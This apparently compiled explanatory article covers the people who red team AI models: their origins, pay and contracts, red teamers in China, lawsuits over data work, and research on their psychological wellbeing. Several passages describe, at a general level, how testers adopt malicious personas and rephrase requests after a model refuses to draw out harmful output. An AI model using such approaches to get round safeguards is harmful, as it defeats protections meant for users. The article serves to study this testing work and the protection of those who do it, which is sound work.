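# The people who red team AI: their work, expertise and wellbeing

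## What AI red teamers do and why researchers study them

AI red teamers test an AI system by acting as an adversary or a vulnerable user and trying to draw out harmful or faulty behavior, so that the system's makers can fix it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft use red teaming on generative AI, which produces text, images or other media on request. Red teamers range from salaried security engineers to members of the public who take part for an afternoon. Some are crowd workers, whom a company pays by the task or the hour through an online platform, usually without an employment contract.

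Governments have also adopted the term. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." and required companies that build large general-purpose models to do it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, which the Council of the European Union adopted in May 2024, requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to disclose how they carry out adversarial testing.

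### From war games to chatbots

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to US military exercises during the Cold War, when planners assigned some of their own people to play the enemy and red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public testing events, describes how computer security adopted the term and the practice. In the 1980s governments and the press treated hackers as criminals. By 1998 the US Senate was inviting a hacker collective to testify about weak security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws through bug bounties. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 to look for offensive and false output as well as security flaws. In August 2023 leading developers opened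 their models to public testing at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference.

Security testers protected systems from outsiders, but a generative model can produce harmful material itself. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that companies need a higher standard for such material because people may think the company itself is speaking.

In AI, "red teaming" now mostly means typing requests into a model and adapting to its responses. Older red teams examined staff and procedures as well as technology, and some people with a security background don't accept the narrower usage. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one practitioner said, but to tell an organization that it needed a risk assessment.

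### One testing session

Before testing starts, the organizers write a threat model, which, according to CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, describes the system, its relevant weaknesses and the situations in which they might appear. They then write instructions, which vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some organizers ask for any bad behavior, while others name a single area, such as medicine, and list what counts as harm within it. The time allowed ranges from thirty minutes to two weeks.

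To test whether a model gives dangerous dieting advice, a red teamer might take on the persona of a user with a history of eating disorders who wants to lose weight. For other harms, the persona is malicious, such as a harasser or a racist, and the red teamer may first have to read up on how such people talk. If the model declines, the red teamer rephrases the request, adds background or approaches the subject differently. Once the model produces a questionable response, the red teamer judges whether it is harmful and how badly, writes up what happened, and starts again. Some organizers have one person write the prompts and another judge the responses.

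Pendse and colleagues use the term "interactional labor" for this cycle of playing a malicious user, drawing out harm, documenting it and repeating the process. When the model politely refuses, the tester's attempt has failed, although the refusal is good news for the model's maker. One red teamer said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red teaming in which testers work from written personas, reports that inside companies this work also competes with product releases for time and attention. Testers can draw some of the personas from their company's own user research.

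Researchers often group red teaming with two older jobs, content moderation and data labeling, as content work, which is paid work that involves producing, reviewing or judging digital content for safety. Content moderators review what users post and remove what breaks a platform's rules. Data labelers sort or rate content so that developers can train or test a model on it. Both work with content that already exists, whereas red teamers have to think up content and then get a model to complete it. Red teamers also review output, much as moderators do. But Pendse and colleagues strongly emphasize the difference between observing content and taking part in creating it, and they expect taking part to carry psychological risks of its own.

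### Five working arrangements

Red teamers who run the same kind of session can work on very different terms. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how the organizer pays them, what expertise the task demands and how closely they are tied to the organizer. Adding the bounty hunters of computer security gives five arrangements that cover most of the field.

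| Arrangement | Job security | Access to the model | Power to refuse a task | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Salary and a continuing job | Widest, often before release | Depends on the manager and the release date | The employer decides |
| Contracted experts | Pay per project, no promise of another | Sometimes unreleased models, for one project | Can turn a project down | Usually under a non-disclosure agreement |
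| Crowd workers | Pay by the task or hour | Whatever the client puts on screen | Can skip a task and lose the pay | The client and platform set the terms |
| Volunteers | None, and no pay | Finished models, for the length of an event | Can leave at any time | Usually wide, within the event's rules |
| Bounty hunters | Pay only for findings the company accepts | Products within the program's scope | Complete | Often only after the company agrees |

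The entries on refusal are mostly inferred from the form of each arrangement, and practice may well differ. The documents give more detail on pay and secrecy. OpenAI tells members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts, that it will pay them for the projects they join and that they can still publish their own research. It also tells them that projects often fall under non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. An expert may decline an assignment, but OpenAI chooses whom to contact for each project, so the expert has no guarantee of being offered another.

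Bounty hunters pick their own targets. OpenAI (2023) opened its bounty program to security researchers, "ethical hackers" and technology enthusiasts. It has since added a public program for safety problems that do not qualify as security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. Singh and colleagues point out that bounty programs use independent hackers without giving them job security. Bounty hunters also face limits on what they can say. OpenAI's security bounty rules, as copied in BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, require hunters to keep their findings confidential until the company authorizes disclosure, typically within 90 days.

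Red teamers supplied by outsourcing firms are a large group that does not fit the table well. The firms pay them by the hour or the task, and they typically work under structured guidelines. They are formally contractors, but they are probably more like crowd workers than like the medical or security specialists whom developers hire individually.

Crowd workers and convention volunteers can both stop red teaming whenever they like, but crowd workers who depend on the platform lose income when they stop, so they are less free to refuse. Volunteers don't lose income, but their influence is limited. Singh and colleagues found that public events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built but give them no direct say over systems still in development.

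### A workshop proposal and what followed

In 2024, Zhang, Shaw and colleagues proposed studying AI red teaming as a form of work. Their paper, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, is a five-page proposal for a one-day workshop and presents no data of its own, though later papers cite it as an early statement of the subject. They warn that repeated exposure to harmful content causes psychological harm, but the research they cite is on crowd workers and content moderators because, they say, few if any researchers had studied red teaming itself.

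They set out three themes. The first is how people conceive of red teaming: what counts as red teaming, how the idea has changed, and its role in the wider effort to build AI responsibly. The second is labor, including who recruits red teamers and who holds power over them. The third is harm to red teamers and how organizations could prevent it.

Six of the twelve authors worked at companies that run red teams, five at Microsoft and one at OpenAI. They included Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded and led Microsoft's AI red team, and Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI. These six gave the group knowledge that outsiders lack, but their employers had a stake in the answers.

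Non-disclosure agreements, contracts that forbid workers to talk about their work, limit researchers' access to red teamers. Zhang and colleagues say that these agreements often make red teaming opaque. Some secrecy is justified, because a red teamer who finds a way to make a model produce something dangerous shouldn't publish it before the company has fixed the fault. But an agreement can be broad enough to cover the task, the pay and how the work affects people. Researchers then struggle to find red teamers, and those who agree to an interview have to leave things out. The sample probably overrepresents people whose employers have little to hide. Written records are also incomplete. Feffer and colleagues, who had to rely on public reports, found some that mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

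The workshop took place on November 10, 2024, in San José, Costa Rica, at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. The organizers planned to publish a synthesis of the day and build a lasting research network, and there is clearer evidence of the network. The list of *Accepted Submissions* includes two employees of Prolific, a platform that supplies crowd workers, as well as Sachin Pendse and Casey Williams, who later wrote the paper on interactional labor with Jina Suh, one of the organizers. In the 2025 article on automation, three organizers and Hong Shen of Carnegie Mellon University argue that developers should use automation to make red teamers more skilled and preserve their judgment, rather than treat human time simply as a cost to cut.

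Alice Qian Zhang, the proposal's lead author, now publishes as Alice Qian and led a second workshop, HEARTS, in Barcelona on April 14, 2026, at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Google and Microsoft staff were among the co-organizers. Red teamers who had never written a research paper could apply by answering a few short questions. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) shifted the emphasis to how organizations can test far more systems while protecting the expertise and wellbeing of the people who test them. They planned one thread on principles and another on practical aids, such as libraries of scenarios and ways to check automated tests against human judgment.

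### The comparison with content moderation

Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues make the broader case for studying red teamers in an essay that, like the workshop proposal, reports no new data. They argue that AI companies are repeating the early history of social media moderation. Platforms hired people to take down bad posts and decided in-house what "bad" meant. They outsourced much of the labor to cut costs, and non-disclosure agreements kept workers from describing their conditions. Lawsuits and press reports eventually revealed some of those conditions. Gillespie and colleagues see the same pattern forming around red teaming, where each company works in private and defines the job to suit its priorities and brand. They want a coordinated network of social scientists to get involved now, and think research on moderation might have changed more if such a network had existed earlier.

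Much of this applies to red teaming, which also involves outsourcing firms and confidentiality agreements. The point about value judgments is perhaps the strongest, because it holds however the workers are treated. Feffer and colleagues found that some organizers never state what counts as a harmful response while others supply taxonomies, and they conclude that whoever writes the instructions limits which harms an exercise can find. That person usually works for the developer or on its behalf. It is harder to establish how much red teaming is outsourced, and to whom. Gillespie and colleagues give no figures, so their comparison is a reasonable warning about outsourcing but not evidence of its extent.

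Other parts of the comparison with moderators fit less well. Moderators face a constant stream of uploads that no employer controls, whereas a developer decides how much red teaming to commission and when. Limits on hours, or rotation between topics, should therefore be easier to arrange for red teamers, at least when a release date isn't close. Status also differs, since some red teamers are well-placed specialists whose employers let them speak publicly. Four from Meta, for example, asked a DEF CON audience in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams". Moderators have rarely had that sort of recognition, and neither have most crowd workers who red team. The tools that shield moderators may also do less for red teamers, because software that blurs disturbing images can't hide a scenario the tester has to invent.

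The comparison with content moderation is hardest to judge on automation. Gillespie and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever fully automate such contested human judgments. Models have improved a great deal since, and 190 of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were automated. But a count of published work is weak evidence of how many hours people work, and people still write the instructions that automated testers follow. Gillespie and colleagues also argue that people are doing this work today and that, as machines take over more of it, companies may give less attention to those who remain. That argument holds even if their forecast is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a precedent in their 2025 article: moderation platforms that automated early expected their moderators to work faster to keep up, and did not give them more support.

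## Hiring and pay: Anthropic's crowd workers and red teamers in China

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers in the United States to attack its language models. They made 38,961 attempts, which the company later released as a public dataset. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes who the workers were, what they did and what they earned. Anthropic collected the data before ChatGPT existed, but the study is still one of the few accounts with enough detail to work out a wage.

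### The task and the wage

Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people complete small online tasks for a fee, and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack and then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. Anthropic told workers to make it "behave badly" and let them choose the subject. After every message, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic didn't define "harmful". Showing two responses doubled the chances of finding a fault and gave Anthropic comparisons for training a second model to score harmfulness. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they faced.

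Each paid task consisted of five conversations. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task, and Ganguli and colleagues found that they could complete at least two an hour. Two tasks an hour paid $15 to $19, at a time when California's minimum wage was $15. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. A Mechanical Turk worker who needed 45 minutes for each task would have made only about $10 to $13 an hour, and the paper doesn't report how many people worked that slowly.

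About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging some 620 conversations each. At Mechanical Turk rates, each of them would have earned about $900 to $1,200 over the whole project. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30 conversations. Anthropic said that the crowd workers cost $60,000 or more in total, and that engineering and computing raised the cost of the dataset at least tenfold. The workers therefore received perhaps a tenth of the money, or less.

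Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. Some were much better than others at drawing out harmful responses, but the study can't explain why. Only 115 of the 324 workers filled in the demographic survey. Of those, 60 were women and 54 were men, 82% were white, and about 64% had at least a college degree. Nobody reported being under 25. Anthropic collected the answers anonymously, so it couldn't match them to individual workers' attacks.

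Paying by the task also affected the data Anthropic received. Some workers submitted the same template sentence repeatedly, changing only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to finish as many tasks as possible in the time available. They also noticed that no one had tried to get the models to write malicious code, and Anthropic's own staff found a type of role-play attack that was missing from the dataset. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, but Anthropic wasn't sure they knew enough chemistry or weapons engineering to judge the responses. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in organizations that specialize in such fields.

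### Safeguards and the mood survey

Before designing the task, Anthropic interviewed people who had dealt with worker safety at large technology companies. It then warned workers about the content, told them to stay within their own risk tolerance, and encouraged breaks. The interviewees also recommended paying workers for their time, because quotas add stress to work that is already upsetting, but Anthropic did so for only part of the project.

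In a follow-up job, Upwork freelancers read and rated 1,000 of the finished conversations. They earned at least $20 an hour, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a chat channel with one another and the researchers. Anthropic gave them stronger protections than the attackers because it thought reading other people's attacks could be riskier than writing one's own. Pendse and colleagues expect taking part in harmful content to carry its own risks, so they might well have worried more about the attackers.

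Ganguli and colleagues say that red team members enjoyed the work, but the mood scores they published come from the reviewers. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers also commented that the tasks were fun.

These numbers are reassuring for a small group with hourly pay and daily contact with the researchers, but they are very weak evidence about the 307 people on Mechanical Turk. The survey was also optional, and anyone who disliked the job could have left before answering it.

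### Experts, platforms and prizes

Companies have since looked for testers with more specialized knowledge. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI first decides which risks matter for a model and then chooses testers to match. It prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. It may also consider age, gender, education, location and languages when deciding the mix of testers.

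When OpenAI advertised its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it asked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical ability. It said that as little as five hours in a year would be useful. On those terms, red teaming is a side job for people who earn their living elsewhere. They may also benefit in other ways, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to a model can give a tester an unfair advantage in research or business.

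Ahmad and colleagues also accept that the work can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalized groups. They call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial". But they present all three as general good practice, not as terms OpenAI guarantees, and they give no pay rates. Anthropic's paper from two years earlier is much more informative about pay.

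Experts' freedom to publish depends partly on how they are engaged. The network's individual members usually work under non-disclosure agreements, but OpenAI supports outside assessment organizations in publishing detailed findings after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

Crowd work has changed as well. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, England, who was about to start a PhD in literature when he saw an online advertisement for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Bindley (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *USA* that Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, hires contractors to give feedback for AI training, and that its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Both firms recruit for AI training in general, and it is unclear how much of the work is red teaming.

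Prizes are open to a wider group. In August 2025 OpenAI ran a red teaming challenge on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, for two models whose weights it had made public. Weedon (2025) reports a prize pool of $500,000 for vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. A contestant could therefore spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else had already found it.

### Who pays for a failed attack

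Most attacks fail, so it matters who pays for the time spent on them. By a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, a Mechanical Turk worker who completed two tasks an hour held ten conversations in that hour, and the attack would typically succeed in three or four of them.

Under hourly pay, the company also pays for the other six or seven attempts, which fail. Anthropic's per-task pay covered them too, because workers were paid for finished conversations whether or not the attack worked, though they earned less per hour if a conversation dragged on. With prizes, testers are paid nothing for failed attempts. If Anthropic had spent the same total on successful attacks alone, it would have paid about $4.30 to $5.40 for each one, and a worker whose attacks all failed that day would have earned nothing. Workers who happened to be assigned to the best-defended model would also have earned less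 for the same effort.

People often disagree about what counts as a success. Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of the 1,000 sampled conversations and compared their ratings with the original worker's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the four was only 0.32. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this to 0.49. When pay depends on results, whoever judges them therefore has considerable power over the tester's income.

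Bounty hunters probably lose more time to failed attacks now than they did in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, and Ahmad and colleagues expect each finding to take more effort and knowledge as models improve. Unless prizes rise to match, bounty hunters will do more unpaid work for each reward. Most people who live on platform income can't take that risk, unlike people with a salary or savings.

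### Red teamers in China

Salaried red teamers don't lose money when an attack fails, but a successful attack can get them into trouble. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They included employees, outsourced testers, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal referrals, so the sample can show that something happens but not how often.

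Some of the red teams were very junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of seventeen senior engineers, whose job was to defend the system and fix its faults. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, although those in their table range from four to fifty people. The imbalance with the blue team probably matters more than the headcount, because a junior tester who reports a serious flaw is telling senior colleagues that their work has failed.

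One outsourcing firm also recruited unusually aggressive users of AI products and placed them among its professional testers. Other testers had little room for initiative. An employee of a social media company worked from a fixed list of keywords, and the outside expert received a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat any of them.

The testers' position was made worse because red teaming often began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay. One outsourced red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another had tested weather forecasting software. Managers at first liked his team's fake disaster reports and thought they might make good publicity, but later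 they were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said. By his account, the team had found a way into the underlying system that the defenders could not fix.

Both of these men worked for outside firms, which may have had a client to keep happy. The closest account from inside a company is milder. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup said early results fell short of the app store's requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. People joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Red teamers clearly face pressure, but these three accounts don't establish that managers in China routinely ask them to lose.

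Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one tester said, and colleagues looked after one another or kept quiet. But an engineer on an AI therapy product said that when a user helping to test it showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet them in person and brought in a counselor. This was easier because the company already worked with counseling institutions, but it shows that an organization can build such help into testing.

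A woman who worked on an e-commerce company's red team said in an interview that men had originally done most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. A senior male colleague resigned and told her that the material had affected his sex life, and a manager said that such work could harm men's health. Managers gradually moved the task to women, whom they saw as more stable and less likely to quit. By the time of the interview, she said, women did all of it. She also said that the atmosphere in the room felt more normal when a woman presented the material than when a man did.

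This account rests largely on her interview. A male university researcher added that colleagues dismissed men's concerns about the arrangement as a cultural misunderstanding, but he doesn't independently confirm that the work was reassigned. Ren and colleagues make the broader claim that women, students and recent graduates frequently do red teaming. Their sample fits the claim about young people, but 15 of the 17 participants were men. The interview does document a manager who recognized a health risk and responded by changing which workers were exposed to it.

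The interview topics that Ren and colleagues list don't include wages, so there is no Chinese figure to set beside Anthropic's.

### Contractors in the United States

Evidence about pay and contracts in the United States mostly concerns data workers in general. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training, waits between tasks, sudden loss of access to work, time pressure and a lack of mental health protections, though workers valued the flexibility. The union has an interest in organizing these workers, but the complaints point to a real problem with quoted rates, which leave out unpaid time. Someone who is paid $20 an hour for four hours and spends a fifth hour waiting or training without pay earns $16 an hour.

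TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned much less, under $2 an hour, for labeling harmful text. That work isn't red teaming, so their pay shouldn't be quoted as a red teamer's wage.

Two lawsuits against Scale AI are more directly relevant. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, filed the first in a California state court in December 2024. He argued that Scale had misclassified its workers as independent contractors, which denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks that California guarantees to employees. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that the company advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then cut or refused payment when a project ran over its time limit. If so, the hourly rate worked much like per-task pay, since workers were not fully paid for the extra time. McKinney also complained that workers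 had too little time to draft safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024).

Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million while denying liability, and the court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The firm thinks the settlement reflects how hard it would be for Scale to pass California's test for contractor status. That may be right, but companies also settle to avoid the expense of a trial, and no court has ruled that these workers were employees.

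The second case is about harmful content. *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that contractors sued Scale AI, Outlier AI and a related company, Smart Ecosystem, in federal court on January 17, 2025. Workforce Bulletin, a blog by a law firm that advises employers, describes their claims. The contractors say they had to enter and monitor material about suicide, child sexual abuse and violence, sometimes in conversations with a model that lasted for hours. The work they describe is very close to red teaming, whatever the company called it. They say it left them with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from acting against one's own values. They also say the companies gave them too little warning and support.

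These claims are still allegations. Workforce Bulletin reports no ruling, and the settlement that King & Siegel describe resolved wage claims in a separate case. The US Department of Labor's investigation of Scale did not settle the matter either. According to Gazetteer SF, the department dropped it in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued over wages.

More recent complaints against these platforms are about privacy. Mercor faced at least seven class actions in spring 2026 after a data breach. In October the European group noyb accused Outlier of tracking freelancers and mishandling their requests for data, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* reported. Scale replied that it discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent.

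Workforce Bulletin advises employers to tell workers what content to expect, let them opt out of disturbing material, and provide mental health care. Anthropic had already warned its crowd workers about such material in 2022 and let them avoid subjects they found upsetting. It was paying them less than $2 a conversation at the time.

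## Psychological effects and protection: a study of content workers

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 employed content workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Later papers on red teamers' mental health rely heavily on this study, although most participants were content moderators or data labelers. Only nine survey respondents did any red teaming, and four of those did nothing else. Seven of the interviewees had red teamed.

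Zhang and colleagues found participants through technology companies, the vendors that supply them with staff, and personal referrals. Nearly all worked full time, so the results don't cover crowd workers or volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that people who found the work unbearable had probably left before the survey.

### Exposure, sleep and use of support

About 61% of respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating harmful content, and 45% spent more than four hours a day on it without a break. The nine red teamers had much less exposure, with a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. But their material was no milder. Eight of the nine worked with hate speech and eight with self-harm content, compared with 78% of the whole sample in each case.

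Sleep quality averaged 3.46 out of 5, which Zhang and colleagues describe as between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale of frequency. Worse sleep was correlated with more hours of exposure each week (0.357) and with longer unbroken stretches of exposure (0.430), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

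These correlations are hard to interpret because their signs are inconsistent. The average of 3.46 falls between "fair" and "good" only if higher scores mean better sleep, but then the positive correlation with hours would mean that people with more exposure slept better. If higher scores mean worse sleep, the correlation of -0.274 between nightmares and the sleep score would mean that people with more nightmares slept better. The researchers may have reversed the sign when they wrote about "lower" sleep quality, in which case their claim holds. Even then, hours of exposure would account for only 13% to 18% of the variation in sleep, and a single survey can't establish that exposure caused the poorer sleep.

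Every respondent had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72% had used it, compared with five of the nine red teamers. This is weak evidence that red teamers use support less, because their rate would have been above average if two more of them had used it.

The interviews suggest several reasons for not attending wellbeing sessions. One red teamer didn't feel affected enough to go. Another interviewee said the sessions weren't open to vendors' staff. A third, who red teamed only occasionally, found that a walk or a game of Tetris was enough after a disturbing image. Some research suggests that playing Tetris soon after seeing such material reduces flashbacks. This interviewee said they might force someone who did the work for six and a half hours a day to play it. Even with these gaps, the sample had more support than the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China,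 most of whose companies offered no formal help.

### Moral injury

The idea of moral injury comes largely from research on war veterans. Pendse and colleagues use a definition by the psychologist Brett Litz and others, which says that people can suffer moral injury by acting against their own beliefs, witnessing such an act or failing to prevent one. Red teamers could face all three, because they write malicious requests, read the responses and may later see the company release the model without fixing the fault.

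Zhang and colleagues found that the better red teamers were at eliciting harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves for having done it. This is unusual, since people can normally take some comfort in being good at a distressing job. A red teamer's skill, however, includes thinking convincingly like an abuser or a racist. One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how the writers used language, and then worked through the material with colleagues.

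It is unclear how common this feeling is, because the paper doesn't report how many people had it or quote anyone describing it directly. At most 16 red teamers across the survey and interviews could have reported it. Later authors often repeat a remark about "scarring" one's brain for money, but it came from a survey respondent whose job the paper doesn't specify.

The researchers then presented their findings to 14 content workers in two workshops and asked them to vote on eleven challenges. Participants strongly agreed that generating or analyzing harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms. Moral injury was among the three challenges they agreed with least, but only one participant identified as an AI tester, so the vote is little evidence against the finding of moral injury among red teamers. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing moral injury in people who draw out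 harmful content with that in people who only view it.

### Why acting out harm might be worse than seeing it

Pendse and colleagues expect that comparison to show more harm among people who take part. They cite studies in which US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. The proposed explanation is that causing harm changes how people see themselves, and that they feel shame or guilt because what they did doesn't match who they think they ought to be.

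Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming may be stressful even though red teamers hurt nobody and know they are typing to a machine. They point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which participants had to give a virtual woman increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. Participants knew she wasn't real, but their bodies and behavior still showed stress. Those who communicated with her only by text were also more stressed than at baseline, though less than those who could see and hear her.

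This shows that knowing a situation is artificial doesn't prevent stress. But most red teaming happens in text, where the effect was weaker, and the reactions that Pendse and colleagues describe are responses to the task, not symptoms that lasted for weeks. Another difference is that the woman in the experiment was the victim, whereas a chatbot that helps a tester write a threatening message is more like an accomplice, and the victim is imaginary. Red teamers also have a good reason for what they do, which might protect them from some of the guilt.

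The paper then compares each part of red teaming with an established profession:

- **Actors** also play malicious or traumatized people. Some who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life.
- **Therapists** also have to think constantly about how people come to harm. They can develop compassion fatigue, a decline in sympathy for others that comes from their work.
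- **Conflict photographers** also document terrible things, and going back over the material can be traumatic in itself.
- **Content moderators** also review harmful material over and over, and many of them suffer persistent distress.

The comparison with actors is the most relevant to the claim that acting out harm is worse than viewing it, although an actor may play a role for months, while a red teamer may drop a persona after a few messages. The research on moderators measures distress in a very similar workforce, but it can't show that the claim is true because moderators mostly view content.

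Pendse and colleagues also cite *AURA* as evidence that red teamers suffer from impaired sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. They conclude that red teamers are "currently experiencing traumatic distress". This goes further than *AURA* does, because its figures for sleep and nightmares combine all 67 respondents, 58 of whom did no red teaming, and the study didn't diagnose anyone with PTSD. Pendse and colleagues' other main source is a newspaper article by two people who had red teamed and found that it took "a deep emotional toll".

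Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, where they said there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. The three papers are also not fully independent, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote them all. The people who reviewed attacks for Anthropic reported little distress, and a 2026 study in Korea has since measured distress before and after red teaming. The idea that red teaming has its own psychological risks is plausible enough to justify cheap precautions, but nobody yet knows how many red teamers it harms or how badly.

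### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Pendse and colleagues take most of their proposed precautions from the four comparison professions, and they cite no trial of any precaution with red teamers. *AURA* ends with eight recommendations, including flexible wellbeing support and tools that workers can adjust to their own sensitivities. Content workers discussed the recommendations in the workshops, but no organization had tried them as a package.

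Actors use "de-roling", a deliberate routine for leaving a character behind. A red teamer could do this by keeping a separate computer profile for testing, or by thinking of the malicious user as another person who works alongside them. Debriefing means talking with others afterward about how it felt to play the role. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers from different companies could do this together, since the non-disclosure agreements that cover the flaws they find may not cover their feelings. A worker would be wise to check their contract before joining such a group.

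Researchers advise social work managers to give each person a varied caseload to prevent compassion fatigue. A red team could similarly rotate people between topics so that nobody spends months on child abuse, though this might not help with guilt about playing an abuser.

Limits on hours have somewhat better support, because studies of moderators link more frequent exposure to more distress. However, the limits only help if teams keep to them when the release schedule is busy. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that their team allowed a fixed number of sessions a week and was "always overbooked". Many content workers also felt pressure to work long hours because managers measured productivity by time or volume, and a cap won't protect workers if keeping to it lowers their performance ratings.

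Some red teamers worked from a prepared list of prompts. One liked being able to think, "I didn't come up with this". Using a list could reduce testers' sense of personal responsibility, though the evidence for this benefit is essentially that one comment. It doesn't reduce their exposure, because they still have to read the responses. It also leaves less room for the imagination that companies hire red teamers for, so it probably suits routine checks better than searching for new faults.

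Peer support has the most encouraging evidence, though it too comes from moderators. Pendse and colleagues report a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, as did those whose employers made mental health services available. Using the services made no significant difference, but the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek therapy, so this doesn't show that therapy fails. Some moderators avoid counselors because they worry that what they say will reach their employer, or that the details will traumatize the counselor. In *AURA*, one red teamer valued group therapy because it showed that colleagues were having similar experiences. Another interviewee felt that work therapy was a waste because it excluded problems from outside work.

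The public red teaming event at DEF CON in August 2023, where more than 2,000 volunteers tested models, had therapists on call. Nobody used them, and the organizers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it, because of stigma or because they don't know it is available. Distress can also appear after the event. The volunteers may well have been fine, since most were there briefly and could leave at any time, but an anonymous survey a few weeks later would have been much better evidence of this than the fact that nobody saw a therapist.

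### Warning crowd workers

Crowd workers rarely have a manager or colleagues to turn to, so their main protection is to avoid a harmful task or stop partway through. They can only do this if the people who post tasks tell them what to expect. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 of these task designers, 16 in industry and 7 in universities. Nine of the 23 had created tasks in which workers attack a model.

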